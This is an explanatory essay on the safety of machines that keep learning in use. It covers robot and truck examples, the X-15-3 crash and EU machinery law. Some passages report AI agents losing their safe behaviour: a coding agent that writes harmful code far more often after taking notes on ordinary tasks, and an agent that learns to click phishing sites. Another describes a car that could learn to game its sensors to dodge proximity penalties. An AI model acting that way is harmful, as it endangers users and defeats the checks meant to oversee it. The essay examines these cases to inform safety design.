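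In a larger simulation study, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) examined safety at the moment when a robot's work changes. They compared eight algorithms on the two running robots and on a robot arm. The arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, with two million time steps for each task. A mug of coffee stood between the arm and its goal. The arm was supposed to leave the mug upright in every task, and the researchers measured safety by the angle at which it tilted.

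When the arm using constrained policy optimisation switched from the tap task to the button task, it tipped the mug much more often for a while, although the rule had not changed. This happened again when the button task returned. The first increase could be due to inexperience with a new movement, but the second is better evidence of forgetting because the arm had already practised pushing the button with the mug in the way.

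Safe EWC avoided these spikes but succeeded in only 14% of its attempts, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimisation. Another safety method had the lowest cost and a success rate of 1%. A robot can have a low cost because it does hardly anything, so a manufacturer who counted only violations might choose a useless machine. The arm's cost totals also varied too much between runs to rank the methods reliably. A further variant gave more protection to weights associated with low cost and left the others freer to change. It completed 79% of its tasks but did not reliably reduce violations, so letting unsafe habits fade was not enough to preserve the safe ones.

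In both studies, the software was told exactly when the task changed, the changes were drastic, and a violation lowered the score without ending the trial. A warehouse truck receives no signal when its task changes. Coursey and colleagues expect smaller, more gradual changes to need less adaptation but be harder to detect, though they did not test this.

The experiments on the physical KUKA arm are a useful check on the simulations and also provide evidence in favour of continued learning. Even when frozen, the policy from the simulator was not perfectly safe on the real arm, because it reached the joint limits at some targets. Further training on both reward and cost reduced this problem. Without elastic weight consolidation, however, the policy became too specialised in the target it was practising and did worse on the others. The version with consolidation adapted more slowly but was the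 only one that improved on the original policy across all four targets.

Josifovski and colleagues then tried the full method on a harder task, in which the arm had to pick up a small box without hitting the stand beneath it. After 100 practice attempts, the success rate rose from 20% to 60% on the real arm and from 20% to 40% in the realistic simulation, and there was no collision cost in the final tests. These averages come from five training runs, so the exact percentages mean little. The results still suggest that freezing a policy is not always safer, because the frozen policy failed more often and incurred a collision cost.

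Software agents have also lost safe responses while learning harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and write itself notes on the strategies that succeeded. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this exercise but only 54.4% when given the notes, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed, so the drop in refusals came from the notes about getting programs to work, not from forgetting in the strict sense. When the researchers added an instruction to treat the notes only as reference, refusals recovered to only 66.9%.

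Agents that did retrain their weights also became less safe. One that taught itself to operate a computer avoided phishing websites before the training and clicked on them afterwards. In two other models, safety scores declined gradually over 200 training steps, whereas the customer-service agent changed suddenly at round 60. All these results come from software alone, and from models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the percentages cannot be applied to a robot. But the same cause applies to robots. If the feedback covers only the task, it does nothing to preserve safe responses that the task does not need.

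A machine that keeps learning sometimes needs to forget. Domberg and Schildbach discarded the car's experience from before each change. They argue that if the car had kept training on experience of good grip, it might have continued to corner too fast with socks on its wheels. Designers have to separate what the machine should unlearn from what it must keep. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing self-evolving humanoids have no explicit safeguard against an update that removes a safety-critical ability.

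### A controller that amplifies the motion

Adaptive control let machines retune themselves long before neural networks were practical. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it works, usually including its gain, which determines how strongly it responds to an error. The controller changes its behaviour in use without learning a policy from examples, and the change can make the machine unstable.

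Suppose the truck is 10 cm to the right of its intended line and the controller steers it back. If each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error, then

next error = (1 − *k*) × present error

With *k* = 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 cm to 5 and then to 2.5. With *k* = 1.5, the truck overshoots, going from 10 cm on the right to 5 on the left and then 2.5 on the right, but it still settles. With *k* = 2.25, the controller amplifies the swing it should damp, and the truck goes from 10 cm on the right to 12.5 on the left, then 15.6 on the right and 19.5 on the left.

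The value of *k* is the controller's gain multiplied by how strongly the truck responds to its steering. Suppose an empty truck has a response of 1 and the controller uses a gain of 0.9. A heavy load reduces the response to 0.4, so the controller gradually raises its gain to 2.25, which brings *k* back to 0.9, and the truck steers as well as before. When someone removes the load, the response returns to 1 at once, and *k* is 2.25 until the controller lowers its gain. The truck weaves more widely with each correction, and its rear end may swing out of the marked lane towards someone the forward-facing scanner cannot detect. The truck would have passed the manufacturer's tests both loaded and empty if the controller had been given time to settle before each one.

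### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, a controller of this general kind contributed to the death of a pilot flying the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew to the edge of space. Near the top of its flight, the air was so thin that the control surfaces on the wings and tail had little effect, so the controller needed a high gain. Lower down, the same gain would have thrown the aircraft about.

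Two of the three X-15s used controllers with fixed gains. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. In 2008 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, rebuilt it as a computer model from published descriptions. The MH-96 compared the aircraft's actual rate of rotation with the desired rate, multiplied the difference by its gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. To set the gain, it watched its own output for the beginnings of an oscillation. In the model this calculation is

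*y* = |*G* δ| − *k*_set

where δ is the controller's output, *G* is a filter that lets through swings of about one every two seconds, and *k*_set is the largest swing the designers would tolerate. When the swings exceeded that threshold, the MH-96 lowered its gain, and when they stayed below it, the gain went up again. The controller therefore kept the aircraft close to the edge of instability on purpose, because that gave the quickest response.

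The MH-96 worked well for years. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, most noticeably during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. Engineers also did not have to work out in advance which gain suited each speed and height. Avoiding this work appeals to makers of learning machines today, but it means leaving out part of the analysis.

NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams* describes the accident in detail. Adams, an Air Force major on his seventh X-15 flight, dropped away from the B-52 at 45,000 feet (14 km). During the climb, an electrical disturbance distracted him and slightly degraded control of the aircraft, but his backup controls were adequate and he continued. He began rocking the wings as planned so that a camera could scan the horizon, but they rocked two or three times farther than intended. Then the nose began to drift sideways. At the peak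 of the flight, 266,000 feet (81 km), the aircraft was pointing 15 degrees to the right of its course. The drift paused and then resumed, and within 30 seconds X-15-3 was descending with its nose at right angles to its direction of travel.

The control room had no display of heading, so nobody on the ground knew. The controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape". Fifteen seconds later Adams radioed that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and then that he was in a spin. X-15-3 had entered thicker air at 230,000 feet and started to spin at about five times the speed of sound. There was no recommended way to recover an X-15 from a spin. Adams held the controls against the spin, and it stopped at 118,000 feet (36 km) through some combination of his flying and the aircraft's natural stability.

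The aircraft was now upside down in a steep dive, but it was still high, and NASA judged that Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Then the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which kept the gain-changing mechanism from reducing the pitching as air pressure increased. The nose swung up and down more and more violently. Near 65,000 feet (20 km), the forces on the aircraft passed 15 times gravity vertically and reached eight times sideways. It broke apart 10 minutes and 35 seconds after launch, killing Adams.

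### What caused the crash

NASA and the Air Force set up an accident board, which took two months and relied heavily on film from the cockpit camera. It found that Adams had let the aircraft turn off course because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. It also found that the electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and given him more to do, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. The board's two main recommendations, neither of which concerned the adaptive controller, were to show the aircraft's heading in the control room and to screen pilots for susceptibility to vertigo.

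Later engineers have questioned how the drift began. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight and, 80 seconds in, cut the effectiveness of the right-hand control surface by 80%. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, stayed about 15 degrees off for a time, then left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun. Its gain system also went into a limit cycle. In this explanation, the drift began with a loss of control effectiveness on one side that the MH-96 could not make up for, and pilot confusion is not needed to explain it.

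The simulation shows that such a failure could have produced much of the sequence, but not that it did. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings of the crash and took the order of events from the radio conversation. They assumed the 80% loss, which is hard to reconcile with NASA's description of control as "slightly" degraded. Their model did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings. It also did not recover from the spin, whereas in the real flight Adams recovered just before the fatal oscillation began.

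They also designed a modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability, and it completed the simulated flight despite the same failure. They concluded that with today's methods all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely, which goes further than their evidence. The proof covers only the failures they wrote into their equations, and their model never came out of the spin, so it cannot show what the new controller would have done in the dive that followed. Their result still suggests that the fault lay in the MH-96's way of adapting, and that a controller can adapt without running so close to instability.

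The record of the other two X-15s does not show how much the MH-96 contributed to the crash of X-15-3. That aircraft was the only one of the three with an adaptive controller, but according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, it was also the only one with advanced pilot displays. The accident board implicated both the controller and the pilot's reading of his instruments.

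Decades later, NASA re-examined the crash in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) tried to resolve "lingering questions" about how the aircraft's systems failed, including the controller, and how the people and the automatic systems affected one another. They described the crash as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident with several causes is not enough to estimate how often such controllers fail.

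Whatever started the drift, the MH-96 would have been hard to assess with methods suited to a machine that does not adapt. An engineer who tested it at a series of fixed heights and speeds might have found it stable at each, because in steady conditions it had time to find a suitable gain. But in the final dive, X-15-3 was losing 160,000 feet a minute, and the controller was already oscillating when the air began to thicken.

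## Hazards from adapting to a site, its people and other machines

A machine that learns from a workplace can fail when its surroundings change, as the MH-96 did in the X-15's final dive. What it learns may be true only of one building, shift or group of people, and may become dangerous when a stranger walks in or the owner changes the working hours. This can happen even if the designer chose the reward well and the machine has forgotten nothing.

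### An aisle that is empty at night

Suppose the driverless truck makes 30 trips a night down the long aisle, and over 20 nights its scanner never detects anyone there. The software then treats the aisle as empty at night and raises the truck's speed there from 1.2 to 2.0 m/s. The change is reasonable given the evidence, because the truck cannot hit anyone in an empty aisle.

The higher speed makes the truck much harder to stop. If the brakes take half a second to act and then take 1.2 m/s off the speed every second, a truck travelling at *v* metres per second needs

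stopping distance = 0.5*v* + *v*²/2.4

which is 1.20 m at the old speed and 2.67 m at the new one. The scanner's field is still 1.3 m long. If someone is standing at the far edge of the field when the truck starts to brake, it will still be moving at 1.8 m/s when it reaches them.

The 600 empty trips do not rule out a person walking down the aisle about once a week. If the chance of meeting someone on any one trip is *p*, the chance of meeting nobody on 600 trips is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰, which is still about 5% when *p* is one in 200. The calculation also assumes that next month will be like last month. If the owner starts a night shift, the 600 trips are no longer evidence about the aisle. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that the usual test of a learned model, on examples held back from training, relies on the same assumption, which often fails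 in use.

The truck drives fast in this aisle because it has plenty of experience there, unlike a frozen model in unfamiliar conditions.

Robots can learn routines of this kind. *Long-Term Robot Navigation in Indoor Environments Estimating Patterns in Traversability Changes* (2019) describes a robot that learns when doors tend to be open and uses the pattern to take shorter paths. In its example, an open kitchen suggests that people are having coffee and that the office doors are closed. *HUMEMBR* (2026) describes a robot with a memory of individual people's habits over several days.

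A moving robot also collects uneven evidence, because it observes only the places where it is. *Non-Parametric Modeling of Spatio-Temporal Human Activity Based on Mobile Robot Observations* (2022) had to correct for this when predicting where people would be. A truck could make the problem worse if its software sends it down the aisle only at hours when it predicts the aisle will be empty, because it would then gather few records from the other hours. These projects show that robots can learn people's routines, and it is a plausible inference from them that such learning could lead to a collision in an aisle at night.

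### Shortcuts copied from operators

Machines also learn from the people who operate them, and workers have good reasons to want this. *User Experience of a Smart Factory Robot* (2016) reports interviews with five assembly workers who had taught a robot where to tighten screws. The workers wanted the robot to adapt more so that they would not have to adapt themselves.

The packing arm that learns from demonstrations could pick up bad habits in this way. Imagine that careful operators keep the arm 50 cm from a colleague's hand, while hurried ones let it come within 20 cm. There are equal numbers of each, but the hurried operators pack twice as many boxes and so supply two-thirds of the demonstrations. Many training methods minimise the squared difference between the policy's output and the demonstrations, which leads the policy to the average:

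(2/3 × 20) + (1/3 × 50) = 30 cm

The hurried operators have more influence because they work faster. A policy that can reproduce several styles might not average them, but it would then come within 20 cm on some boxes.

Demonstrations can also leave out the reason a shortcut was safe. An operator may bring the arm close to a colleague who has just looked up and nodded. If the recording contains only the arm's path, the policy will repeat it even when the colleague is looking away.

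*JEDI* (2026) studies robot arms that follow a few demonstrations without retraining, and warns that they will follow wrong or harmful demonstrations too. It measures how much control the demonstrations have over the arm. The more control they have, the easier it is to teach the arm good or bad behavior. The paper advises owners to control who can add demonstrations and to keep safety limits that do not depend on the demonstrations. The arms in the study worked under human supervision and had an emergency stop and limits on speed and torque.

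In October 2019, Hyundai announced a cruise control that learns from its driver, as reported in Engadget's *Hyundai is building cruise control that mimics your driving style* (2019). According to Hyundai, the system continually learns how far the driver stays behind other cars and how quickly the driver accelerates and responds to traffic. Hyundai said it had programmed the system to avoid learning unsafe patterns, but did not explain in the announcement how the system tells them from safe ones.

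According to a biography of Elon Musk quoted by Greenspun (2023), Tesla's driving software had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023. Staff graded the clips, looking for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the software on the good ones. Grading should filter out crashes and obvious recklessness, but it is less likely to filter out a small shortcut that ended well, because that can look like competent driving on video. Teslarati, a news site that follows the company, reported that US officials were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate habits such as creeping forward at stop signs.

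It is harder to show that a car drove dangerously because it had copied someone. Five former Tesla employees told Reuters (2026) that clips of the software regularly showed it speeding. They did not attribute the speeding to imitation, and it could also have come from a mode Tesla had introduced for more aggressive driving.

### Workers who make way

People also adapt to machines. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) followed knee-high delivery robots through two English towns and recorded about 12 hours of video for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*. A window cleaner stopped work to let a robot pass. A restaurant worker pulled in his trolley and waited for the robot to go by before putting down a traffic cone. Two people walking side by side moved into single file. Most of these adjustments were so slight that nobody remarked on them, but the robots depended on them to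 get through.

If a robot like this learned from its own records, it would learn that its path usually clears. In a warehouse, this could create a loop where workers avoid the truck, the truck meets fewer people and speeds up, and the workers avoid it even more.

The loop can be worked through with invented numbers. Let *p* be the share of trips on which the truck meets someone in the long aisle, and let the software choose the speed

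*v* = 2.0 − 4*p*

so that the truck drives at 1.2 m/s when it meets someone on 20% of trips, and at 2.0 m/s when it meets nobody. Workers avoid the aisle more when the truck is faster, so that

next week's *p* = this week's *p* × 0.9/*v*

The last column of the table gives the truck's speed when it reaches a stationary person 1.3 m ahead. The brakes are the same as before.

| Week | Trips on which it meets someone | Speed | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a person who stays put |
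|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.20 m/s | 1.20 m | stops in time |
| 2 | 15% | 1.40 m/s | 1.52 m | 0.72 m/s |
| 3 | 9.6% | 1.61 m/s | 1.89 m | 1.19 m/s |
| 4 | 5.4% | 1.78 m/s | 2.22 m | 1.49 m/s |
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.89 m/s | 2.44 m | 1.65 m/s |

By the end of these five weeks, each encounter with a person is more dangerous, because the truck can no longer stop in time. It has hit nobody, because everyone who met it stepped aside. At 100 trips a day, the owner would also see daily encounters fall from 20 to about three, and might well conclude that the truck was becoming safer.

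Then a new worker starts. She has read that the truck stops for people, so she keeps checking a label as it comes towards her. In the first week the 500 kg truck would have stopped 10 cm short of her, but now it hits her at 1.65 m/s, which is faster than it was supposed to travel.

The same two rules can also make the truck slow down. Nothing changes from week to week if *v* is exactly 0.9 m/s, which happens when *p* is 27.5%. In a busier aisle, the truck starts below that speed, workers become less careful about crossing in front of it, and it slows down further. A manufacturer that tested the truck in a crowded warehouse might therefore see it get steadily slower, then sell the same software to a quieter warehouse, where it would speed up.

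Real people and software are more complicated than these two rules, but there is evidence for several parts of the loop. People get used to robots quickly. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), people working close to a robot were pausing less and moving at the same time as it after about 30 minutes. The robot was fairly slow and never suddenly changed how it moved, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a truck that had learned a new speed. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a closer case, in which a pedestrian walking behind a delivery robot had matched its pace. The robot stopped suddenly at some floor markings, and he had to throw out an arm to keep his balance.

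Studies of reliance on robots have had more mixed results. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), users grew more confident as they practised, and some came to rely on the automatic functions without recognising their limits. Others stopped using the functions when these failed or were slow. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and many participants who suspected a malfunction were still likely to follow its recommendation. Accepting a robot's advice is quite different from trusting a truck to brake, so the 2025 result is only weak evidence about warehouses.

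Researchers who train robots in simulated crowds have for years considered how people's reactions to a robot could shape what it learns. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses simulated pedestrians that react to one another but not to the robot. It explains that the robot could otherwise learn to earn a high reward by forcing everyone to yield. The researchers took this precaution even though the robot already lost reward for collisions and for coming too close. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses the same setting for the same reason. This is a reason for a design choice and not a measurement, but it comes from people who train such policies. The precaution is impossible for a truck that keeps learning in a warehouse, because the people there react to it.

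A truck that meets few people may also become worse at avoiding them. The robot in *SACSoN* (2023) sought out encounters with people while it collected training data, and this data helped reduce collisions with pedestrians by more than 80%. A policy trained on data collected without seeking people out took no action to avoid an approaching pedestrian. If workers keep out of the truck's way for months, its recent records will resemble this second set of data.

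People also adapt to different degrees. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway and rate their comfort, and the ratings differed from person to person in a fairly consistent way. Some simulations now allow for such differences. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes pedestrians who adapt to the robot with others who ignore it, as the new worker did. The evidence makes the complete loop plausible, but it comes from separate experiments on different robots, and none followed a learning truck and its workers over several weeks.

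### Two machines that adapt to each other

The other party in such a loop can be a second machine. Imagine a red truck from one maker and a blue truck from another that often meet at a blind crossing, where each can go or wait. If both go, they brake hard and lose 10 seconds each. If both wait, they lose 5 seconds each. If only one waits, it loses 3 seconds and the other loses nothing. When the red truck goes on a share *q* of its approaches, the blue truck loses on average

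by going: 10*q*

by waiting: 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 2*q*

The blue truck loses less by waiting once *q* is above 5/12, or about 42%. So if the red truck happens to go slightly more often at first, the blue truck learns to wait. The red truck then loses less by going, and soon it never slows down at the crossing while the blue truck always waits. If the blue truck had gone more often at first, they would have settled into the opposite pattern.

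This arrangement saves time and is safe for both trucks while it lasts, but neither maker tested a red truck that drives through a blind crossing without slowing. When the blue truck is away for repair, its replacement arrives with factory settings and has not learned to wait. A person pushing a trolley out of the blue truck's aisle also does not know to wait, and the red truck's scanner, which covers the space in front, may detect the trolley too late.

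Two machines can also become unstable together if both have learned to correct the same error. Suppose two robot arms carry a long panel, and each learned to level it while a clamp held the other end. Each arm corrects by 1.2 times the tilt. With one arm correcting, a tilt of 10 mm becomes 2 mm the other way and soon disappears. With both, the total correction is 2.4 times the tilt, so 10 mm becomes 14 mm the other way, then 19.6 mm back, and the tilt keeps growing until somebody stops the arms or they drop the panel. Each arm could still have passed all of its maker's tests.

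Both examples are hypothetical and show only that such patterns can arise from ordinary learning. A maker would find it hard to detect these patterns before sale because it seldom has its competitors' software to test against. Ten kinds of adaptive machine on one floor form 45 possible pairs, and a pair may settle into more than one pattern.

Identical machines may behave differently. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), robots assigned to the same task share one policy, but individual robots may run different versions of it while learning continues.

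### A lesson from another site

Those robots are an example of fleet learning, in which many machines pool their experience and all of them receive what is learned from it. Its great advantage is that it provides more experience of rare events. An event that one truck encounters every ten years will happen about ten times a year in a fleet of 100, and every truck can learn from each occurrence.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, up to 96 physical robots practised tasks such as packing phones. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the equipment. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of observations from just before the end, searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trained the shared policy more heavily on what the robots had done in those moments. The success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five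 tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on robots that had contributed no training data.

The last result is good evidence that what one robot learns can help another. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the only goal of the training was to raise the share of successful attempts, and an attempt that narrowly missed someone's fingers could still count as a success.

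The danger is greater when sites differ in a way that the pooled records do not show. Suppose the truck's maker collects night-time records from 40 warehouses. In 36 of them the aisles are empty at night, while in the other four, which have night shifts, a truck meets someone on 20% of trips. If each warehouse contributes equally, the average is 2%, and the speed rule from the earlier example gives

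2.0 − (4 × 0.02) = 1.92 m/s

for every warehouse. In the four with night shifts, the same rule would have given 1.2 m/s if the software had used only local records. Average delivery times across the fleet improve, so the maker's figures give no hint of trouble. The software could avoid the mistake by learning separately at each site or by taking the shift rota into account, but somebody would first have to realise that the rota mattered.

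Another approach is to keep what robots learn at each site separate from the shared model. The system in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) stores each new skill in a separate unit with a record of where it came from. It raised the robots' success rate on slightly unfamiliar cases by 13.9 percentage points without retraining the shared model. A technician who found a faulty skill could at least tell which site had produced it.

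Former Tesla employees' recollections provide some evidence from public roads. Two told Reuters that each update to the driving software improved some behaviour and made other behaviour worse. One former employee said Tesla had trained the software extensively on particular streets in Austin before its robotaxi service opened there, and added, "You can't get creative outside of that." Tesla did not respond to Reuters's detailed questions. These accounts fit the idea that lessons do not always carry over, but the employees did not establish why any behaviour became worse, and forgetting is another possible explanation.

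Fleet learning need not add any hazard, as an example in ISO's 2021 report on machine learning shows. A laser cutter cuts parts out of a metal sheet, then uses 180 pins to push them up and more than 2,500 suction cups to lift them away. Parts vary so much in shape and thickness that some jam. If the first attempt to remove a part fails, the machine tries again in a different way, and if a later attempt succeeds, it sends the data to a central system. That system compares data from many machines and sends the results to every cutter of the same type, so others can remove a similar part at the first attempt.

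ISO found that this learning neither creates a hazard nor makes an existing one worse, because fixed or movable guards keep people away from the cutting table. The guards work equally well whatever the cutter has learned. If it learns something that does not suit its material, the pins push in the wrong place and the part jams, but nobody is within reach. A truck that shares a floor with people has no such barrier, and the learning changes its speed and route, which partly determine whether it can stop in time.

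ISO's reasoning would not apply if the cutters also learned when to unlock their guards, because its report does not cover AI in safety systems. Jams could also put workers at risk. If what the cutters learned in workshops that cut thick steel caused more jams in a workshop that cuts thin aluminium, workers there would have to open the guards more often, and their safety would depend on the cutter stopping every time.

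## Which learned changes a manufacturer can foresee

The guards on the laser cutter protect people whatever the machine learns. A truck that works among people has no such barrier, so its manufacturer has to predict before sale what it may learn to do. European officials doubted that anyone could predict this completely, and the law that followed does not require a complete prediction.

### The Commission's doubts

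The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes between behaviour that a manufacturer can determine in advance and behaviour that it cannot. EU law already required manufacturers to assess the first kind over the product's whole life. Where the outcome cannot be fully determined, according to the report, the assessment made before sale "may no longer reflect the use, functioning or behaviour of the product".

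The officials expected this to become a problem later. They explained in a footnote that people mostly used "self-learning" for machines that learn during training, and that such machines did not necessarily keep learning after sale yet. For the time being, therefore, autonomous behaviour did not mean that a product was performing tasks its developers had not foreseen. That may be true, but a foreseen task can still be dangerous in a situation the developers did not foresee. Cruise's developers had planned for the taxi to pull over after a collision, but doing so was dangerous because a pedestrian was under the car.

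The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which compared ways of replacing the old Machinery Directive, says that a machine that learns and adapts in use could come to operate in ways the designer did not consider in the original risk assessment. The Directive also had no requirements to stop control systems from producing unsafe, unpredictable results while learning. The report's examples of machines coming onto the market include a robot that follows an operator round a warehouse and memorises routes and obstacles as it carries loads.

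Most of those consulted in an earlier evaluation of the Directive, however, thought it took sufficient account of new technology to a moderate or large extent. Commission staff also overstated the problem when they wrote that the risks of mobile collaborative robots depend "almost entirely" on the AI program. The imaginary truck's risks also depend heavily on its brakes, weight and conventional scanner. The staff's example of dependence on the AI program, the quality of image recognition, is as much a problem for a frozen model as for one that keeps learning.

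The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) listed, among the problems to solve, whether manufacturers could carry out a "full risk assessment" of machine learning before sale. The final law requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee, but not to predict everything a machine may learn.

### The duty in Annex III, Part B

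Part B of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the manufacturer's hazard analysis to include hazards that might arise during the machine's lifecycle and that are foreseeable, when the manufacturer places the machine on the market, "as an intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. The evolution must also result from the machine being designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy".

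A hazard need only be possible to count as one that "might arise", because the manufacturer estimates its probability later. The Regulation defines a machine's lifetime as lasting until someone discards it, so a change that takes five years to develop matters as much as one that appears in the first week.

The date of sale determines what the manufacturer has to know. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product in the EU, and the Commission's general guidance on product law applies this to each machine, not to the model. Suppose trucks sold in 2027 learn to cut corners when they turn. The manufacturer can then foresee the same change in trucks it sells in 2028, even if the design is identical, and has to assess it for them.

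The Regulation defines foreseeable misuse, which concerns how people behave, but does not define "foreseeable" itself. British law offers one way to decide whose foresight counts. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) explains that a manufacturer in Britain claiming that a harm was unforeseeable must show this objectively, without allowance for its own personal qualities. If EU courts took the same view, a manufacturer could not excuse itself by showing that its engineers had little experience of machine learning.

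Part B also covers risks from machines that interact, but only if somebody has arranged and controlled them to work as a single whole. Two robot arms that carry a panel together would normally meet this condition. The red and blue trucks that meet at a blind crossing would not, because they come from different makers and only share a floor. Their makers would have to find the hazard under the general duty to identify hazards, which covers the conditions the manufacturer foresees and "foreseeable abnormal situations".

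### What "intended" excludes

The word "intended" could refer to the results of learning or to the learning itself. If it refers to results, the manufacturer must assess only the changes it wants. The truck's maker wants quicker deliveries, and could argue that it never intended the truck to drive past the packing benches. On this reading, the duty would leave out most of the dangerous changes, because no manufacturer wants them.

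If "intended" refers to the learning, the duty covers any foreseeable hazard from a learning process that the manufacturer built in, whether or not it wanted the result. This reading seems better. The ergonomic requirements of Annex III refer to machinery "with intended fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which most naturally means machinery that evolves by design. The history also supports this reading, since the European Commission was worried in 2020 about self-learning machines taking decisions that depart from what their producers intended, and it would be odd if the law that followed left those decisions out.

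On the better reading, the word "intended" still excludes some changes. A fault may corrupt the truck's weights, or an outsider may feed the truck misleading experience. An owner may also install another company's learning software on a truck its maker sold with a frozen model. None of these is an evolution the maker intended, though other parts of the Regulation may apply to them.

The choice of reading may matter less in practice than it seems, because Part B adds intended evolution to the risk assessment without limiting the assessment to it. The manufacturer must also identify the hazards that the machinery may generate, and this requirement does not mention intention. A manufacturer that foresaw its truck passing the benches would therefore have a weak excuse for leaving that behaviour out of the assessment.

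The rules on misuse also cover some of what people teach machines. If the instructions tell operators to keep the packing arm 50 cm from a colleague's hand, a hurried operator who brings it within 20 cm is misusing it in a readily predictable way. The maker has to consider that misuse, and would struggle to do so properly without asking what the arm will learn from it. A separate rule forbids control systems from making a self-evolving machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, whether or not the maker foresaw the change.

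### Foreseen, missed and unforeseeable changes

Whether a change is foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. A manufacturer can predict that a truck rewarded for quick deliveries may drive faster, but not that it will pass the third packing bench at 1.9 m/s in its eleventh week. Dogramadzi and colleagues similarly write that hazard analysis can identify the logical types of hazard but not every instance, so engineers have to supply the instances from knowledge and intuition.

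A manufacturer needs to describe a learned change only precisely enough to choose a protective measure. "The truck may exceed 1.2 m/s wherever it can drive" is enough to justify a speed limiter, even if the manufacturer doesn't know at which bench or on which day this will happen. At this level of detail, the manufacturer should foresee both the higher speed and the route past the benches, because it can work out both with simple arithmetic on the reward.

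Other changes are foreseeable but easy to miss, because the people who know about them may not be doing the hazard analysis. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe a self-driving car that loses points for getting too close to other cars. It could learn to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. Similarly, a truck that loses points whenever its scanner detects someone nearby could learn to pass people on the side the scanner does not cover. Its records would show fewer close encounters even though it was driving closer to people. A specialist in reinforcement learning would probably think of this, but a brake engineer doing the analysis might not.

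The truck that forgets to slow at blind corners belongs in the same group, since researchers have studied forgetting for years but a truck's designer may not know their work. A truck might also learn to wait in front of a fire exit between jobs because many deliveries start nearby. The designer could easily overlook this hazard because a stationary truck looks safe.

Unforeseeable changes are hard to illustrate, because anyone who can describe an example has to some extent foreseen it. In a hypothetical case, another company launches a truck in 2030 whose scanner causes faint interference in the older truck's readings. The new trucks enter only empty aisles, so the older truck learns to speed up whenever it picks up the interference. An update then allows the new trucks into occupied aisles, and the older truck speeds up there too. Nobody selling the older truck in 2027 could have predicted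 this, because the new truck did not yet exist.

A manufacturer may not foresee what a truck will learn, but it can foresee the resulting hazard of the truck driving too fast towards a person. A truck can do only what its motor, weight and surroundings allow, so a designer who starts from those physical limits can protect people against many causes that nobody has thought of. The distinction between an unforeseen cause and a foreseeable hazard also matters in compensation claims, where producers may have a defence if the state of knowledge could not have revealed the defect.

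### ISO's argument for the existing method

ISO had been more confident in January 2021, three months before the Commission's proposal, when it concluded in its technical report on machine learning that the ISO 12100 method was enough for machines with limits set in advance. ISO did not set out its argument in steps, but the conclusion needs five premises:

1. The manufacturer can specify limits that matter for safety.
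2. The machine stays within them.
3. The designer can identify the hazards that learning may bring.
4. The designer can judge the risk of everything the machine may do within the limits.
5. The protective measures work whatever the machine learns.

A manufacturer can realistically set limits for a vehicle, such as the maximum speed and boundary in ISO's example of a self-routing vehicle. It is harder to be sure that the limits cover the right quantities. In another ISO example, a packaging robot learns how to load a pallet without exceeding a set size or weight, and ISO found no effect on safety. Yet a stack can meet both limits and still topple onto the person who collects it. A robot with hand-written rules could also build an unstable stack, but its manufacturer could test those rules once and rely on the result.

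ISO assumed in its report that the machine would stay within its limits, and excluded machines designed to go beyond them. The report does not clearly cover or exclude a machine that is meant to stay within its limits but learns to exceed them.

ISO also analyses hazards less thoroughly than its conclusion suggests. Its table lists the same hazard, collision, for vehicles with and without AI, although ISO acknowledges in the accompanying text that AI may introduce new hazards. The risk estimate covers only collisions, so it omits the risk of a load sliding off in a sudden turn.

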